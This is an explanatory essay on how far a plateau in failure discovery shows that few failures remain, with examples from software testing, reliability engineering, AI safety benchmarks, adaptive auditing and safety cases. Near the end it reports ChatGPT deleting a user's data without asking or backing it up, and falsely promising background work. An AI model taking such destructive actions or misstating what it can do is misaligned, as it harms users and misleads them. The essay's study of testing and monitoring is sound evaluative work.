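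*e*^(−λ)(1 + λ)

| Missing mass | Expected discoveries in 1,000 tests | Chance of at most one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.3% | 3 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.0005 |

A stretch this quiet is about 1,500 times as probable with a missing mass of 0.1% as with one of 1%. Multiplying the earlier odds by this number, the *likelihood ratio*, gives the new odds. If the team initially thought 1% was 100 times as likely as 0.1%, it should now think 0.1% is about 15 times as likely as 1%.

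The ratio drops to about 810 if the team uses its exact result, one new kind, because "at most one" also includes finding none. Either ratio is strong evidence against a missing mass of 1%. But finding at most one new kind in the stretch is likely at both 0.1% and 0.01%, so it does little to distinguish them.

Now suppose the missing mass is 0.1% under each of two rival explanations. Under the first, the converter has no other failures. Under the second, it also mixes up customers' files when two conversions overlap, a failure the team's tests cannot trigger. The quiet stretch has a probability of 0.74 under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The team should therefore be as worried about mixed-up files as it was before testing, even after a million more tests of the same kind.

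The team leader will seldom compare two such precise explanations. She wants to know whether few failures remain, and that claim can be false in several ways. Suppose she thinks that if it is false, there is a 90% chance that the missing mass is 1%. She gives the other 10% to a missing mass of 0.1% accompanied by many failures that her tests cannot reach. If the claim is false, the probability of the quiet stretch is then

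0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.74 ≈ 0.074

If the claim is true and the missing mass is 0.1%, the probability is 0.74. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 10, not 1,500. Further quiet testing can shrink only the first term, so the ratio cannot exceed 10. In general, if unreachable failures account for a share *u* of the ways the claim could be false, a plateau can multiply the odds that the claim is true by at most 1/*u*.

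The discovery curve contains no information about *u*, so the leader has to estimate it from prior knowledge. She could check how many of the failures that customers reported in earlier versions could have been triggered and detected by the team's tests. Most of the curl vulnerabilities that became known in 2026 were of kinds that a typical fuzzer would not have detected. For a maintainer who relied on fuzzing alone and put *u* at 80%, a plateau could have raised the odds that few unknown failures remained by a factor of at most 1.25, however long the fuzzer ran.

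### Eddington's net

The astronomer Arthur Eddington described a similar problem in *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939). An ichthyologist whose net has a two-inch mesh examines his catch and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. When an onlooker objects that the net could not have caught anything smaller, he replies that whatever his net can't catch is outside the scope of his science. A test team does the same if it defines failures as only those its tests can detect. Its claim that few unknown failures remain may then be true, but customers will still encounter the failures its tests can't detect.

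In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) analyses a version in which every fish in the net is more than ten inches long. One hypothesis is that all the fish in the lake are that long, and the other is that only half are. If the net catches fish of every size equally well, a catch of ten long fish is certain under the first hypothesis and has a probability of 1 in 1,024 under the second. If shorter fish slip through the net, any ten fish caught will be long under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

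Sober also uses likelihoods to examine the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Suppose palaeontologists look for a fossil intermediate between two species and don't find one. This is evidence against common ancestry if common ancestry would have made a find more likely, but it may be very weak evidence. If the chance of a find was 1% with a common ancestor and zero without one, the search was 99% likely to fail even if the species shared an ancestor. The evidence is even weaker for the fault that makes the converter send a contract to the opposing party once in 100 million uses. The fault had about one chance in 10,000 of appearing during the team's testing, so not seeing it multiplies the odds that it exists by 0.9999.

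In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects that probabilities do not explain how scientists who study the distant past argue. These scientists often cite missing evidence even when they had little reason to expect to find any. Brewer thinks this is justified because it lets them investigate related hypotheses, such as assumptions about why the evidence might be missing.

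Testers can also use a plateau this way, as a reason to investigate. A quiet month is a good reason to check whether the test machines still record failures and whether the archive contains any 900-page contracts. But a team deciding whether to release still needs to know how probable the quiet month would have been if many failures remained.

### The rule of three

Testers often want an upper limit on a failure rate rather than a comparison of two hypotheses. If *n* independent tests show no failure, the *rule of three* gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*. The reasoning is the same as for the road test of emergency braking, with tests in place of kilometres. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.3%, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

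After 1,000 clean tests, the chance that the rate is below 0.3% depends on what the team had reason to believe before testing. It is about 95% if the team began by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. But if the team had good reason to think that there was a 90% chance of a rate of 0.4% and a 10% chance of a rate of zero, there is still about a 14% chance after those tests that the rate is 0.4%.

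A team should not expect a clean record to last, even if it starts by considering every failure rate equally likely. On that assumption, the chance that the next *m* tests will all be clean after *n* clean ones is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 1,000 clean tests, the chance that the next 1,000 will all be clean is only about 50%.

The team can apply the same reasoning to new kinds of failure by fixing the list from the first 9,000 tests and counting how many of the last 1,000 show a failure not on it. If only one does, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the 95% upper limit on the missing mass is 0.47%. This limit is much lower than the general error bounds of 5% and more, and it requires no assumption about how rare the undiscovered kinds are. But it holds only if the team decided to set the last 1,000 tests apart before seeing the results.

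### Very high reliability

For the most dangerous systems, meeting the rule of three would take an impossible amount of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They think a target of this order is reasonable for critical avionics. Even a system that just meets it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure across 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

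To show with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once per billion hours, a developer would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy of the system. A much shorter run without failures provides almost no evidence that the system meets this limit. A system that failed once per million hours, 1,000 times the permitted rate, would still have a 95% chance of running for 50,000 hours, nearly six years, without failing. A system that met the limit would almost certainly do so too, so the likelihood ratio of the worse system to the better one is about 0.95.

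Running many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With ten copies on test, the average wait for the first failure is about 114,000 years. With 10,000 copies, it is 114 years, and an estimate of the failure rate from that single failure would still be very imprecise.

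Repairing faults and projecting the improvement with a reliability growth model may save less time than a developer hopes, because later gains in reliability can take proportionally more testing. Littlewood and Strigini show this in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.7, but the total testing time rose by a factor of 12. Their explanation is that the faults that cause failures most often are found first, and removing the rarer ones that remain improves the program less.

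Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure rate had fallen steadily over six versions and extended the trend to one failure per billion hours. To reach that rate, the developers would have to remove about 17 faults. Finding the last one would take about 42 years, even if the program handled only one input a minute in use and 1,000 a minute in testing. This assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data. If the later faults are rarer than the trend predicts, finding them would take longer than estimated.

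The repair also weakens the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can increase the failure rate by any amount. To show that the last repair was harmless, a developer has to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. If the target failure rate is very low, this takes as long as the original demonstration.

Another possible shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide each output. Butler and Finelli calculate that such a system would fail about once per 100 million hours of operation if each version fails once in a million runs, the failures are independent, and the program runs once a second. They assume that the system fails only when two versions fail at once.

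On those assumptions, the chance that at least two versions fail on the same run is about 3 × 10⁻¹², or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at 3,600 runs an hour. But this result depends critically on the versions failing independently. If they don't, the chance of failure could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour. To show that two versions rarely enough fail together, the developer would have to measure an equally small probability, which takes as much testing as measuring the whole system.

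Littlewood and Strigini conclude that nobody had a method for demonstrating such high reliability in systems that depend on complex software, even by combining several sorts of evidence. This does not imply that the systems are unsafe. Yet people have continued to recommend statistical tests for them. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing of software at its most demanding safety level. Another part of the standard states that showing very high reliability this way is very difficult.

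### What a clean set of prompts can show

Kaur applies the likelihood ratio to safety tests of AI models. Suppose a model gives no harmful answer to the 520 requests in AdvBench, and a tester wants to know whether its rate of harmful answers to such requests is 0.1% or 0.05%. The likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower one is

(0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

A tester who began with even odds should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%. If the model had given one harmful answer, the ratio would have been 1.54, and the probability would have risen to about 61%.

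The closeness of the two rates only partly explains why the evidence is weak. Even if the alternative is a perfect model that never gives a harmful answer, the ratio is 0.999⁵²⁰, or about 0.59. A clean result on 520 requests cannot count more heavily than that against a harm rate of 0.1%.

*Evidential ceiling* is Kaur's term for the largest change that a single result can make within a given testing budget. The table shows how many independent prompts a tester must run, all without harm, to reduce the odds of a given harm rate relative to a rate half as high.

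| Harm rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur says safety benchmarks are not worthless, and the first row supports this. At a harm rate of 1%, the 520 prompts cut the odds by a factor of nearly 14. But the largest of the eight test collections that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, too few to halve the odds at a harm rate of 0.01%. Even 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

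The column a developer needs depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do and on what was known before testing. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would do *L* times as much harm as delaying a safe one, and the odds that the model was unsafe were *O* before testing. Release has the lower expected harm once the odds fall to 1/*L*, so the test has to multiply them by 1/(*LO*) or less. If *L* is 100 and the odds were even, the developer needs a hundredfold reduction. If earlier evidence had already lowered the odds to one in ten, a tenfold reduction is enough. The developer needs more evidence when failures are severe, because *L* is large, but severe failures are also often rare, and each clean prompt provides less evidence against rare failures.

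Kaur's calculation also covers skilled attackers, treating a whole campaign as one trial. In an invented example, a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so its failure reduces the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it would still succeed against 90% of unsafe models but also against 85% of acceptable ones, its failure reduces those odds by only a third. To interpret a failed campaign, developers therefore need to know how often it would succeed against acceptable models as well as unsafe ones. Kaur acknowledges that the rate for acceptable models is harder to measure.

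### Stopping when the curve looks flat

The calculations so far assume that the team fixed the number of tests in advance. In practice, many teams keep testing until the curve looks flat. Suppose the converter team decides to stop as soon as it has run 1,000 tests in a row without a new kind of failure, and suppose the discovery rate never falls. It can stay nearly constant for a long time if thousands of very rare kinds remain. With a chance of discovery *p* on each test, the average number of tests until the first run of *r* tests without a discovery is

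((1 − *p*)^(−*r*) − 1)/*p*

| Constant discovery rate | Chance that 1,000 tests chosen in advance show nothing new | Average number of tests before 1,000 in a row show nothing new |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 1,700 |
| 0.3% | 5% | 6,400 |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 30,000 |
| 1% | 0.004% | 2.3 million |

If each test has a 0.3% chance of revealing a new failure, a batch of 1,000 tests chosen in advance has only a 5% chance of revealing none. But a team that keeps testing until 1,000 tests in a row reveal nothing new will eventually get such a run, after 6,400 tests and 19 discoveries on average. If it then applies the rule of three to those 1,000 tests, it will report with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.3%, a result it was bound to reach. If the true rate is 0.5%, the team will report the same limit after about 30,000 tests on average, and it will be wrong every time.

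Microsoft's old fuzzing rule has this form. It required 250,000 iterations since the last serious bug. If a fuzzer kept finding serious bugs at a constant rate of 12 per million iterations, the program would pass after about 1.6 million iterations on average. The rule still screens out much worse programs, because when discoveries are frequent, a clean run of that length takes impractically long to occur.

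The error comes from dropping the earlier tests. If the discovery rate is 0.3%, the full record contains on average 19 discoveries in 6,400 tests, which correctly suggests that rate. A likelihood ratio calculated from the full record does not depend on why the team stopped. But if the discovery rate has fallen, as it usually does, the early discoveries make the program look worse than it now is. The team therefore has a good reason to concentrate on recent tests, but it needs a way to do so without choosing the most flattering stretch.

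### Betting against a high discovery rate

*Anytime-valid* methods keep their error rate no matter why the team stops testing. They can be understood as a series of bets. The team starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis that the discovery rate is at least 0.3%. After each test, it multiplies its money by the probability of the result at a lower rate, such as 0.1%, divided by the probability at 0.3%. A test without a discovery multiplies the money by 0.999/0.997, or about 1.002, and a discovery divides it by three.

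If the rate is exactly 0.3%, the average multiplier is

0.997 × (0.999/0.997) + 0.003 × (1/3) = 1

At higher rates it is less than one. The team therefore cannot expect to make money if the hypothesis is true, and Ville's inequality limits its chance of ever reaching 20 dollars to at most 1 in 20. The team can check the results after every test and stop whenever it likes, and reaching 20 dollars is still evidence against the hypothesis at the 5% level.

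With no discoveries, the team reaches 20 dollars after 1,495 tests, and each discovery means it needs about 548 more clean tests. In the example with 19 discoveries in 6,400 tests, the team's dollar would have shrunk to about 0.03 cents by the end of its first clean run of 1,000, so the team would not have stopped.

The rule of three corresponds to a riskier bet, that there will be no discoveries. This bet reaches 20 dollars after only 998 clean tests, but a single discovery loses everything. A team that restarts its count after each discovery is in effect betting a new dollar each time and ignoring the dollars it has lost.

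To allow for a discovery rate that falls during testing, the team can split its dollar among bets that start at different points. If it puts ten cents on each of ten starting points chosen in advance, early discoveries cannot affect the money not yet bet. A late ten-cent bet needs about 2,640 clean tests to reach 20 dollars by itself, compared with 1,495 for a bet of the whole dollar starting at the same point.

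This method needs no assumption about how rare the remaining kinds of failure are. It does assume that the program and the way of drawing tests stay the same, so that the missing mass can only fall. A repair or a new fuzzer seed could raise the missing mass again after the team has won its bet.

### Audits that change course

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to audits in which earlier results determine the next test. It defines a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a chosen share of use and on which the system's average score is below a chosen threshold. An auditor repeatedly picks a group that looks weak, draws a test from it and updates two bets.

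The first bet is against the hypothesis that no failure mode exists. Suppose the threshold is 83% correct and the auditor bets that the true figure in the chosen groups is 63%. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.37/0.17, or about 2.2, so four wrong answers in a row turn 1 dollar into more than 20. A small audit can therefore show that a system has a failure mode.

Passing the audit takes longer. The second bet is against the hypothesis that by test *m*, the last in the budget, the auditor will be choosing only groups on which the system fails. Zhou and colleagues prove that a valid method's probability of passing a system before test *m* cannot exceed the method's permitted error rate. Until then, an auditor who is about to find a failure mode may have the same record as one who never will, so an early plateau cannot justify a pass, however flat it is.

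A system that passes after test *m* has passed only that auditor's search. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass can certify the whole system if the auditor is sure to converge on a failure mode whenever one exists, but only as the budget grows without limit. They warn against broad claims based on a weak auditor.

In one experiment, researchers simulated a system that answered science questions and made it worse at chemistry. Auditors who followed a fixed plan, such as sampling evenly from every subject and level, often passed the system anyway. Auditors who used earlier results to choose the next question found the failure mode more often. When the system had no failure mode, these auditors needed more tests to pass it, because they were better at finding its weakest areas.

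The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as whether a patient has stable housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but as little as 58% of the time in some of the 28 categories. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories, but it learned to concentrate on those with low agreement.

The guarantee holds only if the tests represent each group as it occurs in use. Zhou and colleagues say that if auditors write their own tests, the result applies to the auditors' mix of inputs, which may differ from the mix in use. In both experiments, only groups that made up at least 5% of the inputs counted. A failure that occurs once in 100 million uses, such as sending a confidential contract to the opposing party, hardly changes the average score of a group that large, so a system with that failure could pass such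 an audit.

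## Tests that can strengthen the argument

A plateau in failure discovery is better evidence that few unknown failures remain if the team also tests the assumptions behind that inference. Several procedures can test them, but each adds an assumption of its own.

### Overlap between independent teams

Suppose two teams test the converter without comparing notes. The first finds 30 kinds of failure. The second finds 20, of which 15 are also on the first team's list. The second team has therefore found half of the first team's failures. If it was equally good at finding the failures that the first team missed, its 20 are half of all there are:

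*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m* = (30 × 20)/15 = 40

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of kinds of failure each team found, and *m* is the number both teams found. The two lists contain 35 different kinds, so five should remain undiscovered.

This is capture–recapture. Biologists catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch are marked. Unlike the removal method, capture–recapture does not require the two teams to put in equal effort.

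The estimate is too low when some failures are much easier to find than others. Suppose the converter has 20 easy failures and 60 hard ones. The first team finds all the easy ones and a sixth of the hard ones, while the second finds 70% of the easy ones and a tenth of the hard ones. On average they find 30 and 20, with 15 in common, as before. But the converter has 80 kinds of failure, so 45 remain unfound, not the estimated five. The formula gives a low estimate because the teams' findings overlap so much, but nearly all of that overlap comes from the easy failures.

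A conventional confidence interval does not protect against this error, because it allows for chance but not for differences in difficulty. In the example, the 95% interval runs from 35, the number already found, to about 46. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer intervals to single estimates because intervals convey more information, which is good advice as long as readers remember which errors an interval covers.

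Failures that neither team can find are missing from all three numbers in the formula. For example, if both teams convert one document at a time, neither can find the failure that mixes up two customers' files. If one team tests contracts and the other tests letters, their findings will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high.

It is therefore important to check that the searches are separate. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes ISENSE, a tool that treats successive samples of crowdworkers' reports as the captures. This is convenient, but if all the workers follow the same instructions on the same kind of phone, more samples will not reveal failures that appear only under other instructions or on other phones.

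### Accuracy in software inspections

In a software inspection, several people read a document separately and list its defects. Capture–recapture has been used since 1992 to estimate the total number of defects, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. The first engineers to try it did not know the true number, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors found them plausible, but people who have all missed the same defects would probably find a low estimate plausible.

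Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, compared estimates of the number of defects with known totals, using eight requirements documents inspected by software professionals at a NASA centre. To see how the number of inspectors affected the estimates, they calculated one for every possible group of two or more people who had read the same document.

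The median estimates were consistently too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough to be useful, and with three, even the preferred method had a median error above 27%. With four or five inspectors, methods that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had median errors between 5% and 16%.

Briand and colleagues recommended the jackknife, an estimator of the total number of defects. Its simplest version takes the number of defects found and adds (*k* − 1)/*k* times the number that only one inspector found, where *k* is the number of inspectors. If five inspectors find 22 defects, ten of which were each found by just one inspector, the estimate is 22 + 0.8 × 10 = 30. Some other estimators had median errors closer to zero but occasionally gave totals several times too high.

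A 16% error in the estimated total number of defects can mean a much larger error in the number remaining, which is what a manager deciding whether to stop wants to know. If a document has 30 defects and the inspectors have found 22, an estimate 16% too low gives a total of about 25, so the manager expects three more defects when there are eight.

The totals may also have been incomplete. Briand and colleagues write that the defects in the NASA specifications were found in later stages of development, so the total would not include a defect that nobody noticed. If there were any such defects, the estimates were even further below the true number than the study could measure.

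If a method's estimates are always too low by a similar amount, one could use past inspections to correct them. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that a correction based on experience improved their estimates. However, Briand and colleagues describe an experiment with this approach in which people looked for spelling and grammar mistakes in a text, not for software defects. In 2000, *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* tried to correct estimates using the estimation errors from other inspections. It identified theoretical limits to the approach, and the data confirmed them.

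Two test teams are too few to give a precise count of the remaining failures. Still, if two capable teams search the same program and find few of the same failures, many probably remain. A large overlap is weaker evidence that few remain, because both teams may have found only the easy failures.

### Planted faults

In 1972, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting faults in a program to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a colleague hides 20 faults in the converter. Without knowing where they are, the test team finds 16 of them along with 40 real faults. It has found 80% of the planted faults, so if it has also found 80% of the real ones, there are 40/0.8 = 50 real faults and ten remain.

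The calculation depends on real faults being as easy to find as planted ones. Briand and colleagues report an objection by John Musa and his colleagues that planted faults are much easier to find, which makes the estimate too low. If the team finds 80% of the planted faults but only half of the real ones, the converter has 80 real faults, 40 of which remain.

Twenty planted faults also give an imprecise estimate of the team's success rate. If the team finds 16 of them, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 56% to 94%, which corresponds to between 42 and 71 real faults. If it finds 160 out of 200, the range for real faults narrows to about 47 to 54. Planting more faults reduces this error but does not make the planted faults more realistic.

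Testers can get more realistic faults by putting back old ones that developers have repaired. Faults that the team's own tests once revealed are certain to be of a kind those tests can find, so it is better to use faults that customers reported after earlier releases, which the tests used at the time missed.

Planting faults is probably more useful for finding gaps in a test method than for counting faults. A colleague could plant a fault that swaps two columns of figures and another that appears only when two conversions overlap. If the team finds neither after 10,000 tests, then a clean record is weak evidence that the software has no faults of those two types. This conclusion holds even if planted faults are easier or harder to find than real ones. But someone has to think of a type of fault before planting it, so the method cannot reveal a gap that nobody suspects.

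### Forecasts fixed in advance

A team that believes its discovery curve can use it to predict the next stretch of testing. It writes down the forecast, the number of tests and the result that would count as a miss, then runs the tests. The three models fitted to the converter's discovery curve earlier make different forecasts for the next 10,000 tests:

| Model | New kinds expected in the next 10,000 tests | Chance of finding none |
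|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto | about 0.01 | 99% |
| Two groups of failures | about 5 | 0.7% |
| Logarithmic | about 5.5 | 0.4% |

If the team finds five new kinds of failure, the first model is clearly wrong. The result does not help to choose between the other two, although they imply completely different numbers of remaining kinds. A forecast can therefore test a claim about the discovery rate over roughly the period it covers, but it can seldom test a claim about the total number of kinds.

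A forecast that covers only a few tests is easy to pass. At the Good–Turing estimate of 0.08%, the team should expect 0.8 new kinds of failure in the next 1,000 tests. If the estimate is correct, there is about a 5% chance of finding three or more, so the team might count that result as a miss. But if the true rate is 0.3%, almost four times the estimate, the forecast still has a 42% chance of passing. The team also has to set the number of tests in the forecast, not the number of weeks, or it could pass by testing less.

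Models that fit a curve have not done well when their estimates are compared with known totals. Engineers adapted the ideas behind reliability growth models to inspections, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) reports that the resulting estimates were less accurate than those from capture–recapture. In *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection*, Padberg describes one such method, which ranks the defects by how many reviewers found each one, fits a falling exponential curve, and takes the total from where the curve crosses a chosen line. Padberg cites several studies that found both this method and capture–recapture too unreliable for practical use, because both methods sometimes produce wildly wrong estimates and a manager cannot tell in advance which ones are wrong.

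Padberg's own method uses records of earlier inspections. For each possible number of defects, it calculates what share the reviewers would have found and how much their results would have differed, then checks how often past inspections had a similar pattern. He tested it on 16 inspections from the same NASA experiments, estimating the total number of defects in each by using the other 15 as the past records. He discarded the estimates for half of the inspections because the method marked them as unreliable. The average error for the other half was 6.6%.

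Giving no estimate is better than giving a confident wrong one. But 6.6% is probably too optimistic for a new project. The 16 inspections covered only four documents, with some changes between the two years, so the records used to estimate each inspection included other inspections of nearly the same document. Padberg also divided the inspections into halves after seeing how the method performed on all of them. A stricter test would be to finalize the method first and then apply it to documents that nobody had yet inspected.

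Even a correct forecast leaves the question of reach open, because the next 10,000 documents come from the same archive.

### Fresh testers after the plateau

The team can check the reach of its testing directly by bringing in people or tools that played no part in producing the plateau. The new testers should choose their own inputs and ways of recognising a failure, and they should not see the list of known failures until they have finished. Someone then compares their findings with that list.

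Suppose a fresh team runs 1,000 tests on documents supplied by law firms and finds six kinds of failure that are not on the list. The old estimate was 0.8, and the chance of finding six or more at that rate is about 1 in 5,000. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the most likely ones are the new documents or a better way of noticing errors. The team can then check whether its old tests could have triggered each failure and, if so, whether it would have recognised the failure. If the old tests could not have revealed five of the six, the leader should give much more weight to failures her tests cannot reveal the next time discoveries level off.

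In August 2026, AISLE's system reported vulnerabilities in curl that the maintainers accepted, soon after two other companies' tools had found none.

A fresh search that finds nothing new is harder to interpret, because the testers may have been unskilled or rushed. They can show their ability by testing a copy of the converter from before the repairs. Suppose they find 30 of the 40 known kinds of failure and no others. If eight unknown kinds remained and each was as easy to find as the known ones, the chance of missing all eight would be about 1 in 65,000. But unknown failures are usually harder to find. If the testers had only a 10% chance of finding each one, they would miss all eight 43% of the time.

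Fresh testers may also have unnoticed things in common with the old team, such as having learned from the same manuals or using the same software library to check their results. Once the team has repaired the failures that a new method found, that method is no longer new, and finding little on a second run is just another plateau.

### Monitoring after release

A developer that monitors its system after release can revise its claim as evidence arrives, so the claim doesn't have to be final. Koopman and Wagner recommend this for self-driving cars because no affordable amount of testing can show before release that fatal crashes are rare enough. They would have the developer release the car once the evidence supports a reasonable expectation of safety, then use data from the road to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

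They do not accept a plan to fix bugs later as an excuse for weak testing before release. They also think waiting for several fatal crashes before acting is unacceptable. The developer should track earlier signs of trouble, including near misses, as aviation does.

Near misses can provide a much earlier warning than crashes. Suppose a fleet drives ten million miles a month, with one serious crash per 100 million miles and one near miss per million. It has about ten near misses a month and one crash every ten months. If an update doubles both rates, the developer can expect about 20 near misses the next month. At the old rate, a count that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The developer might wait five months for the next crash. This works only for hazards that usually cause near misses before they cause crashes.

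Many developers first release a product to a small group. OpenAI argues from its employees' experience with the long-running model that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. But a small group is unlikely to encounter rare failures. At a million documents a day, the converter sends a contract to the opposing party about once every 100 days. In a pilot with 1% of the customers, that failure would take about 27 years on average to occur, so the pilot would almost certainly end without revealing it.

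Users also have to report failures, or the developer has to detect them some other way. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that Bucholz and Laplante had earlier adapted capture–recapture to users' reports, but conceded that it could not account for defects that go unreported because they rarely appear. Automatic crash records don't depend on users' reports, but they miss silent failures such as swapped columns.

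*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find such failures in ChatGPT through users' reactions. Reasoning models, which Sheahan calls AI judges, look for past conversations in which the user's mood worsened. They then assess whether something ChatGPT did could have caused the change and group similar cases. The judges use only conversations from people whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

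A user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without asking what the user meant or making a backup, and the user reported losing all their data. A tester who read only the code might have missed the mistake, which became clear only when the user explained what had happened. In another case, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

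Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. These conversations are a good place to look for violations, but most violations occur elsewhere. If mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and those are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they account for only about 18% of the conversations with violations. The judges would also miss a wrong answer that the user happily accepts, because the user's mood doesn't worsen.

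The judges found some known differences between models without being told what to expect. For example, they found more tone problems in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o, which matched public complaints that GPT-5 was less warm. This is a useful check, but it does not show what share of unknown problems the judges find.

Sheahan also compared the judges with human experts on real conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5 was better than the older models o3 and o1 at finding real problems and rating their severity. GPT-4o and GPT-5 wrote the replies being judged, so GPT-5 was partly judging its own work and may have missed mistakes that it also tends to make. The human labels reduce this concern only for problems that the experts recognised.

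### Stating the claim in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Engineers begin one at the start of development and revise it until the system is retired.

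Feakins and colleagues object to proposed safety cases for advanced AI that call a system safe because its developer cannot find problems with it at release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. A plateau in failure discovery should likewise be one piece of evidence in a larger argument. But AI developers often cannot trace a model's behaviour back to a design decision, so they have less evidence of other kinds and depend more on tests.

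In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working towards safety cases. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed them among the processes the company had introduced.

If a safety case relies on convergence, it should give a reader enough detail to check the claim and to know when it no longer holds. The converter team could write:

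| Item | Entry for the converter |
|---|---|
| Failure kinds counted | Failures that need separate repairs. The checks detect crashes, files that do not open and missing text, but not altered figures. |
| Effort | 10,000 tests of one build, with the last 1,000 set apart beforehand. |
| Test distribution | Documents drawn at random from the company archive and converted one at a time. Arabic contracts make up 2%. |
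| Estimate and bound | An estimated 0.08% chance that the next test shows a new kind, with a 95% upper limit of 0.47%. |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Three or more new kinds in the next 1,000 tests, any confidential file sent to the wrong person, or a change to the program or its customers that the tests do not cover. |

The withdrawal rule should be based on the failure rate that matters to the decision. Finding three new kinds of failure in 1,000 tests would be surprising if the rate were 0.08%, but at 0.47% it would take nine or more to be equally surprising. A company that could tolerate a rate of 0.47% might therefore keep the product on sale after finding three, while one that needed the rate to be no higher than 0.08% should reconsider.

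The entries also show which parts of the safety case need other evidence. The tests do not check figures, so the team needs a separate check that the numbers in a converted document match the original. The tests also never run two conversions at once, so the team could design the converter to handle each customer's files in a separate process with no access to other customers' files. If the separation works, it prevents the mix-up even if no test could trigger it. Customers convert more Arabic contracts than the tests do, so undiscovered failures could be up to ten times as likely in use, which raises the upper limit in use to 4.7%.

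After release, someone has to watch for events that would require the team to withdraw the claim. Koopman and Wagner recommend linking each safety indicator directly to the safety case. For the converter, one indicator could be the share of customers' documents that are Arabic contracts. If that share rises from 20% to 60%, failures that occur only in those contracts become 30 times as likely in use as in the archive. The team then has to withdraw the 4.7% limit, even if no customer has reported a failure.
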